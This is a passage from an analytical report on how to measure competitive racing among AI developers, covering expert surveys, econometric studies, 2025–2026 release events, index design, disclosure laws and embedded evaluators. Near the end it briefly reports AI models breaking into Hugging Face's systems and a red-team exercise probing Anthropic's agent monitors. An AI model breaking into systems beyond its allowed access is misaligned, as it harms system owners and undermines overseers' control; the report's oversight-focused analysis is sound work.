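One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as developers or states rushing to build and use AI for an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with the two other top-rated risks. If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6%, with a 95% interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. With pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures, they put it at 7%.

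| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The large proportional fall may mean the experts think competition is easier to tackle than the other three risks. However, the measures in the study were deliberately vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

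The ratings measure how much harm the experts expect from racing, not how hard anyone is racing. An expert who thinks the race is mild but very dangerous could give the same rating as one who thinks it is intense but fairly safe.

The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who choose to study a risk may be especially concerned about it. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

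The survey is also not fully independent of other evidence about racing, because one participant, Stephen Cave, co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric. The experts saw each other's answers between rounds, so a researcher who wants independent opinions should use the first-round ratings.

Most outside experts can't know why a company moved a launch date. Its own staff might, but no one seems to have published a survey that put such questions to a random sample of employees at the frontier developers. An outside body could run one and keep the answers from employers. The best questions would be about events, for example "In the past six months, did a rival's release change the date or the testing of a model you worked on?" The surveyors could then ask whether the change made the work more or less cautious.

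Such a survey wouldn't need many people. If 300 randomly chosen Anthropic employees all answered, the result would usually be within about six percentage points of the figure for the whole company. If only 200 of them answered and 60% of those said yes, the share among all 300 could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, depending on what the other 100 would have said. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 10% to 100% consistent with the signatures.

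## Telling racing apart from fast progress driven by technical opportunity

Until someone runs such a survey of employees, outsiders have to judge from developers' visible behavior, which can look the same whether developers are reacting to each other or to the same technical opportunity. For example, when chips get cheaper or a research team publishes a better training method, releases speed up across the industry even if no developer is paying attention to its rivals.

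### How a common cause imitates a race

Suppose Alder and Birch ignore each other, but both depend on the supply of chips. Swings in that supply give each developer's effort a variance of 4 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Each also has ups and downs of its own, such as a failed training run, which add a variance of 1. Each developer's total variance is 5, of which 4 is shared, so the correlation between their efforts is 4/5 = 0.8 (1 would mean they move exactly together), even though neither reacts to the other.

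If there is no common cause and the two race, each adding half a unit of effort for every unit the other adds, the correlation is again 0.8. This follows from the formula 2*k*/(1 + *k*²), where *k* is the reaction coefficient of both, here 0.5. The same correlation can therefore come from no racing or from a great deal of it.

We can correct for a common cause by measuring it and subtracting its effect, but the measure has to be very good. If it captures three quarters of the variance due to chip supply in the example without racing, the remaining shared variance is 1, equal to each developer's own variance, and the correlation is still 0.5. Getting the correlation below 0.1 would require capturing about 97%. A correlation that survives an imperfect control is therefore only weak evidence of racing, while one that disappears is better evidence against it.

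### Controlling for opportunity in drug research

The correlation between rivals' spending disappeared in the best-known study of this kind, *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994). The study used confidential records from ten large drug companies covering more than 17 years. The records listed spending by research programme, such as work on one class of blood-pressure drugs, so the two economists could compare companies looking for the same kind of drug.

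The researchers needed a measure of opportunity that did not depend on the companies' own spending. As Cockburn later explained in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999), a chapter in a book from the health economics institute OHE, perhaps the most successful approach was to find the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treat each one as marking the start of research on its subject.

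Companies' investments in the same programme were very weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared when Cockburn and Henderson accounted for technical opportunity. Year-to-year changes in spending were also uncorrelated. The best predictor of a company's spending was its spending the year before.

They also found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. This suggests that one company's success didn't use up the discoveries available to the others, as it would in a gold rush. Companies seem to have learned from each other's research, and many of them could win something.

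This is good evidence against the simplest kind of race, in which each company matches its rivals' spending. It doesn't rule out subtler kinds, as the two economists stress. A company that is far behind may rationally give up, which would weaken the correlation even though the company is reacting to a rival. The sample is also small, and it covers the search for new drugs but not their testing and launch, where companies might be in more of a hurry.

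Budgets that adjust slowly could also hide a company's reaction to its rivals. Suppose a company keeps 90% of last year's budget and adds 5 cents for every dollar its rivals spend. The effect is small in the first year, but if the rivals keep spending at the same level, the company's yearly budget eventually rises by 50 cents for every dollar they spend per year (0.05 ÷ 0.1).

Using this design for AI would bring a further problem, because competitors write many of the field's most influential papers. The paper describing DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, would count as opening a technical opportunity, so controlling for it would also remove any reaction to DeepSeek as a rival.

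### Comparing leaders with followers in disk drives

Another approach is to compare companies that have the same technical opportunities but different positions in the race. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) compares makers of computer disk drives, an industry where the company with the densest drive could take customers from all the others. If opportunity alone determined how fast companies innovated, leaders and followers should have innovated at about the same rate.

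Companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after Lerner allowed for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and companies entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, for example among companies that made drives for their own computers, as one would expect if rivalry caused it.

A leader may be slow to adopt new technology for reasons unrelated to its rivals' behaviour. When an established maker of hard disk drives releases a new drive, it loses sales of its older ones, whereas a newcomer has no older drives to protect. Igami (2013) modelled the industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that this concern could explain at least 51% of the gap between established companies and newcomers in adopting new technology. It held established companies back despite strong reasons to move before their competitors. Followers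 may also improve faster because copying is easier than inventing.

AI doesn't obviously follow the disk-drive pattern. Of the 17 times that a new model took the top score on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI overtook itself eight times. If four developers had been equally likely to set each new record, the leader would have overtaken itself about four times on average, with only a 4% chance of doing so eight or more times. One reason OpenAI overtook itself so often may be that delaying a new model does little to protect a leader's older ones, since most of the market share those models lose goes to rivals. But OpenAI may also have split its progress into more releases, and a leader that keeps improving could be racing to stay ahead or just taking advantage of a good technical opportunity.

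### Finding a group that competes less

The most convincing of these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), compares biologists who do the same work under different competitive pressure. They work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. An international database records when each team collected its data, when it submitted the finished structure and how well the structure fits the data, so speed and quality are both measurable.

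Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first solved for its protein. They used facts known before each structure was solved to predict how much attention it would attract, then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted attention) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Among ordinary laboratories, promising proteins were about 60% more likely to have teams racing to solve them. The laboratories finished the structures of promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

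But promising proteins might be harder to solve well. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% at other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear that someone would beat them. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, and the quality of their structures fell much less. Comparing the two kinds of group suggests that competition cut more than four months from the work on a promising protein and lowered its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

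The mapping groups were also faster overall, by more than a year on average, partly because they rarely wrote papers. Someone who compared only average speeds would have concluded that the groups under less competitive pressure were racing harder. The evidence of competition was that the other laboratories hurried most, and did their worst work, on the proteins that rivals were most likely to want.

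An experiment pointed the same way. Researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others. The group expecting a rival also scored 3.4% lower on the researchers' index of planned quality checks.

The survey asked about hypothetical projects, and only about one in ten of the biologists who received it completed it. The comparison with the mapping groups assumes that promising proteins were equally difficult for both kinds of laboratory. If the mapping groups cared a little about being first, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate.

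How the researchers measured competition also mattered. Structures that were actually raced over at a late stage had almost the same quality as the rest. Scientists usually can't see who else is working on a protein, so they respond to the rivals they fear, and a count of actual races doesn't measure that fear well. A study of AI developers should likewise record which rivals a company expected at the time, including any that turned out not to exist.

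AI has no good equivalent of the mapping groups, since university and government laboratories have far fewer chips than frontier developers. A comparison within one developer might work better. For example, a company may use the same chips and research to build a coding model, which has many close rivals, and a weather model, which has few. If it cuts testing time mainly for the coding model as rivals get closer, cheaper chips would not explain the cut, although a difference in the two models' risks might.

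### Three events in AI

An event study compares behaviour after a dated event with what would have happened without it. The best evidence of what an AI developer would have done otherwise is a plan from before the event. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three events.

| Event | If developers are racing | If opportunity sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | OpenAI releases models earlier than it had planned | OpenAI keeps to its dates, and developers adopt R1's methods |
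| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | OpenAI moves staff from other projects and launches sooner | OpenAI launches its next model when it is ready, and other projects continue |
| Pauses and lull, summer 2026 | Rivals use a pause to pull ahead, or pause only because another developer has | Developers slow down together only if something affects them all |

DeepSeek's R1 doesn't seem to have changed the release date of OpenAI's next model, o3-mini. On 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out, Sam Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested o3-mini and said it would arrive in about two weeks. A week after R1's release, in what sounded like a reaction to a rival, he called R1 impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, as scheduled. The outside safety tests could hardly have been shortened because of R1,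 since they had finished before R1 came out.

OpenAI may have moved other launches whose original dates it never published. It dropped its plans for a separate o3 release, then restored them in April. But the people who told the Financial Times about o3's short tests said OpenAI was trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and did not mention DeepSeek.

R1 is also a poor test because DeepSeek published the model's weights and described its training. Every developer learned a cheaper way to build reasoning models just as OpenAI gained a competitor, so even a clearly accelerated launch could have resulted from either the new method or the competition.

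The "code red" is better evidence of racing. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. A new technical opportunity would not explain why a company that needed revenue delayed advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge reported that the company had planned to release it later that month, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it.

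OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason it came out that week. That may be partly true, because nobody can build a frontier model in ten days. The rivalry most plausibly changed the last stage. By Epoch's dates, GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after OpenAI's previous release near the frontier. If the original date was between 18 and 31 December, the gap would have been 35 to 48 days, so OpenAI shortened it by 20% to 42%.

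But the next gap was 56 days, so the two averaged 42. Bringing one launch forward may only have lengthened the wait for the next. OpenAI had another 28-day gap in March 2026, without any announced emergency. No one could tell from the dates alone that OpenAI was reacting to Google in December. The evidence for that is the memo and the reported change of plan, neither of which establishes that OpenAI cut safety tests.

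In the summer of 2026, the leading developers appeared to slow down. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation on 19 August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI had paused development of some models while it investigated possible misalignment.

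The lull is harder to find in the release dates. On the day of Siegler's article, at most 26 days had passed since Anthropic's last release near the frontier and 41 since OpenAI's, less than their median gaps of 56 and 49 days over the previous year. The pauses affected training and unreleased models more than the public release schedule.

OpenAI's pause suggests that fear of rivals does not always override caution. It does not show that racing had eased overall, because several common causes could have slowed both companies. Their models had broken into real computer systems, the White House was preparing to vet new ones, and Siegler suggests that the companies may have run short of computing power. He also suggests that they might have wanted to limit spending before selling shares to the public, or to shut out competitors. A company also loses less ground by pausing when its rival has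 paused too. Without dated records of each company's decisions, outsiders can't tell whether one company's restraint influenced the other's.

Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content for others to lead at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit if either does well. Their relaxed attitude is therefore weak evidence about developers without such stakes.

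### How much opportunity can explain

There is a strong case that AI would be moving fast even without racing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. Weekly use of the marketplace they studied grew from 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Even a company with no competitors would hurry to serve a market growing that fast. AI that helps to write code and run experiments also speeds up every company that has it. In the three events above, rivalry visibly shifted a launch by weeks and changed the priority of some projects, but the models themselves had taken months to build.

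This case is more persuasive about speed than about safety. Testing happens in the last weeks before a launch, when a rival's release is most likely to matter, so a race that adds little to the yearly pace of progress could still remove much of the time for testing.

The argument also treats racing and opportunity as alternatives, when opportunity can cause racing by raising the prize. Zhang and colleagues found that the market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. If a delay loses a developer 5% of the market, it costs about twelve times as much money at the end of that year as at the start. The most promising proteins likewise attracted the most competition. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations, so the prize doesn't have to be huge to cause racing.

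If technical opportunity and rivalry amplify each other, no single figure measures how much of the speed comes from racing. Suppose an industry's pace would be 100 with neither, 110 with rivalry alone, 150 with opportunity alone and 200 with both. Rivalry adds 10 to the pace without the opportunity and 50 with it, so racing accounts for 10% or 50% of the total increase, depending on which factor is added first. For deciding whether a joint slowdown would help, the useful comparison is between 200 and 150, because the opportunity would remain without the rivalry.

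For the same reason, researchers should be cautious about controlling for falling prices as a measure of technical opportunity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to new models entering the market, and rivalry may have sped up their release. If so, controlling for prices would also remove some of the effect of racing.

### A setback that hits only one developer

The best test of racing would be an event that slows one developer without giving its rivals new technical information, such as a fire at a data centre or a court order against one company. A rival's success, such as R1, is a poor test because it also shows other developers what is possible.

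The example of Alder and Birch shows how well this would work. The correlation between their efforts is 0.8 whether they move together because of a common cause or because each reacts to the other. Suppose a fire directly reduces Birch's effort by three units. With a common cause, Birch's effort falls by 3 and Alder's stays the same. If each instead has a reaction coefficient of 0.5, Birch's effort falls by 4 and Alder's by 2, because each cut prompts a further cut by the other.

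Events in the summer of 2026 almost provided such a test. In June, a US government directive led Anthropic to take two new models offline while OpenAI's next model was still unreleased. If OpenAI had then delayed its launch and added tests, reduced competition would have been a good explanation. But within about two weeks the government had also limited OpenAI's release, so both companies had been set back.

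Every month, developers could file their planned launch dates and testing schedules with an outside body, which would keep them sealed until after each launch. When one company had a setback, researchers would compare its closest competitors' plans before and after, using developers in other parts of the market as a control. They would count changes in either direction, since a competitor might relax or try to pull ahead. If plans typically shift by four weeks for unrelated reasons and a rival's setback shifts them by two, researchers would need about 30 such setbacks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

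They would also have to watch for side effects, because Birch's customers and unused chips might go to Alder. Both would normally encourage Alder to expand, so neither would explain it if Alder instead gave its testers two more weeks as soon as Birch was out of action.

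## Combining the indicators into one assessment

Sealed records of launch plans would take years to build up, so an assessment made today has to combine indicators that are each weak on their own. The two options are an index, which averages the indicators into a single score for each developer, and a table, which gives each indicator its own row.

An index is easy to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in one line that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh in the AI Safety Index. But somebody has to decide how much each indicator counts, and that decision can determine who ranks first.

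### How weights decide the result

Suppose developers are scored from 0 (no sign of racing) to 100 (strong signs) on three indicators: how far they have brought their launches forward, how much safety testing they have cut, and how fast they are adding data centres. Developer A scores 80, 20 and 50, and developer B scores 40, 70 and 50.

| Weights (launches, testing, data centres) | Developer A | Developer B | Higher score |
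|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50 | 53.3 | B |
| 2, 1, 1 | 57.5 | 50 | A |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.5 | 57.5 | B |

B seems to be racing harder than A if the indicators have equal weights, but A seems to be racing harder if launches count double. The ranking switches once launches count more than 1.25 times as much as testing, and nobody knows the right weights that precisely. Each indicator's scale affects the ranking in the same way. If launch scores ran from 0 to 200 while the others ran from 0 to 100, launches would count double even with equal weights.

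The separate scores are more informative than any of these averages. A has hurried its launches but kept most of its tests, whereas B has cut much of its testing, so a regulator concerned about safety would want to talk to B first. A table can also list each one's rival, if there is evidence of who it is.

The table should therefore be the main result. Anyone who also needs a single score should fix the weights before collecting the data, and report how far the weights could change without altering the ranking.

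### Missing data, direction and shared causes

Suppose B stops disclosing its testing. If the index averages the other two indicators, B's score falls from 53.3 to 45, below A's 50, so B gains by hiding its worst result. Filling the gap with an industry average also helps any developer that is worse than average. Calculating the score twice, with the missing value at 0 and then at 100, is safer. B's score could be anywhere from 30 to 63.3, so B could rank above or below A.

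Total security spending doesn't belong in an index, because more racing may push it up or down. Parts of it may still be usable. For example, dropping a protection just before a launch is a sign that a developer is sacrificing security for speed, regardless of its total budget. Developers can also become either more or less careful in reaction to rivals, so the table needs one column for the strength of the reaction and another for its direction.

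Indicators that share a cause add less information than they seem to. For example, a new supply of chips can both shorten release intervals and raise investment. If chip supply affects three indicators and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 as a result, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.15 independent indicators would (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8)). Grouping such indicators and giving the group one weight helps avoid counting the shared cause several times.

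It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. For example, the Financial Times report on o3 could count as evidence about testing time and as insider testimony. Outside scorecards already include marks for external testing and safety frameworks, so they work better as a check on the finished table than as another row in it.

### Checking where a number comes from

Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics*, last edited in January 2026, credits RAND with an estimate that competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations at major AI companies by 40–60% since 2023. A sound estimate of this kind would be among the most valuable figures in any assessment, so this one is worth tracing to its source.

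The first step is to open the original, which the wiki cites only as "RAND AI Risk Assessment". A companion page, *Racing Dynamics*, repeats the figure and discusses one RAND report by name, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025).

That report contains no such estimate. It presents a game-theory model in which two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. Accelerating improves a country's chance of getting there first, but if either country does it, both suffer the same loss from the added risk of catastrophe. Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains the country 20, before subtracting the shared loss. If that loss is 15, each country accelerates whatever the other does,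 and both end up 15 worse off than if neither had. If the loss is 25, each country does better to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

Abraham and colleagues leave companies' tactics out of their model and assume that accelerating means giving less priority to reducing risk. So their report can't support a claim about how much testing companies have cut.

RAND may have published the 40–60% estimate somewhere else, but neither wiki page explains which companies it covers or how anyone measured the change. Until someone finds the original source, the estimate should not be used in an assessment.

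The next step is to check whether apparent confirmations are independent. The companion page presents the RAND figure as support for a table in which four kinds of safety work shrank by 68–87%. But the table came from an existing page of the knowledge base, and the same durations appear in the wiki article that makes the RAND claim, so the page is using one part of the wiki to confirm another. The figures also don't match, since every reduction in the table is larger than 60%.

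Attribution can also be lost as people and software repeat a claim. The wiki article's machine-written summary gives the 40–60% figure without mentioning RAND, and changes the starting point from 2023 to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

According to the same article, safety budgets at major companies fell from an average of 12% of research and development spending to 6% between 2022 and 2024. The article gives no reference for this claim. Developers don't publish their safety spending, so to measure the drop, an outsider would have needed confidential figures from several of them, covering three years and using one definition of safety.

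The companion page gives a ratio of $10,000 spent on capabilities for every $1 spent on safety, whereas a 6% share for safety would be about $16 for every $1. The page divides $100 billion of investment in AI by $10 million of public funding for safety, which leaves out what the companies spend on safety.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Indicators tend to become less reliable once companies know they are being judged by them. Suppose regulators start judging companies by how long outside testers have access to a model before launch. Alder used to give two testers a nearly finished model for one week of full-time work. It now sends them an early checkpoint four weeks before launch but still pays for only one week of their work. Access time has grown from 7 days to 28 with no extra testing. The testing may be worse, because the results now describe an earlier version of the model.

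Developers can manipulate other indicators in similar ways. A developer can raise its safety share by relabelling product work as safety work, or lengthen its measured release intervals by shipping updates without a new version number.

The best protection against gaming is to pair each indicator with a measure that is hard to fake. For access time, this could be the number of person-days testers spent on the final version and the list of tests they completed. If access time grows and these don't, the increase is cosmetic. Researchers should also record when an indicator began to affect a company's reputation or legal position, and be wary of sudden improvements after that date.

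Official data can mislead even if nobody is gaming them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driverless cars. California collected reports of disengagements, in which a car's automated system stopped driving during a road test. The state did not design these reports to rank companies by safety, although they look like such a ranking. Companies tested on different routes, and the reports left out simulations and tests on private roads. The state later changed its reporting rules, which makes different periods harder to compare.

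Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes. AI incident counts likewise need to be adjusted for how much work the AI does. If Alder has six incidents in 3 million hours of work by its AI agents, and Birch has two in half a million hours, Birch has fewer incidents but twice the rate.

### What the law makes available

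Disclosure rules now cover part of what an assessment needs, although officials see more than the public does.

| Source | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where these help to manage serious risks | Full reports on each model's risks and tests, and reports of serious incidents |
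| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Individual incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports, due within 72 hours |
| American securities filings | Revenue, total research spending, large purchase commitments and serious cyber incidents | Draft filings that a company submits confidentially |

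SB 53 is especially useful for tracking commitments. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification may be vague, but it gives researchers a dated statement to compare with rivals' launches. For each new frontier model, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though developers may redact trade secrets.

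Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether it hurried because of a rival.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish its original launch date, the number of days each tester worked, its safety spending or the safety-team requests that managers refused. These records would best show whether a developer is racing and what it has given up.

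### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to a developer's offices could see such records. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They worked at OpenAI for six days, but couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often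 unreliable.

The heads of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. The company could redact sensitive passages but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

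The redaction rule matters because companies may consider the most informative evidence too sensitive to publish. Anthropic did when METR ran a separate study in October of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Evaluators may also come across commercial secrets by accident, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before working for a competitor.

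These proposals concentrate on the risks of AI that companies use internally, so evaluators could carry them out in full without learning anything about competition. But Charnock and colleagues say that embedded assessments could later check whether companies keep promises to slow down. To measure racing as well, evaluators would mainly need access to launch plans, test plans and the reasons for changes to either. For example, an evaluator who had seen the original test plan could confirm, without relying on a leak, that a company had cut a test from four weeks to two after a rival's announcement.

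### A minimum report for each release

Six items per release would cover most of what an assessment needs.

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Launch dates | The date planned three months earlier, every later change, and the actual dates of announcement, early access and general release |
| Testing time | For each tester, first access, arrival of the final version, and person-days worked on each version |
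| Tests | Any test that the developer dropped, shortened or postponed since its last model, with the reason |
| Safety share | Safety's share of research staff and research compute since the last release, under a narrow and a broad definition |
| Commitments | Each change to a safety or security promise, and whether the new model would have broken the old version |
| Rivals | Each decision about timing, testing or safeguards in which a competitor's actions played a part, and whether the result was more or less caution |

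Developers could fill in the first five items from records they probably already keep. The last item depends on their honesty, so an embedded evaluator should check it against internal messages and interview the people who made the decisions. Launch plans could stay sealed until the model was released. A developer with nothing to report under an item would write "none", so a blank would always mean it had declined to answer.
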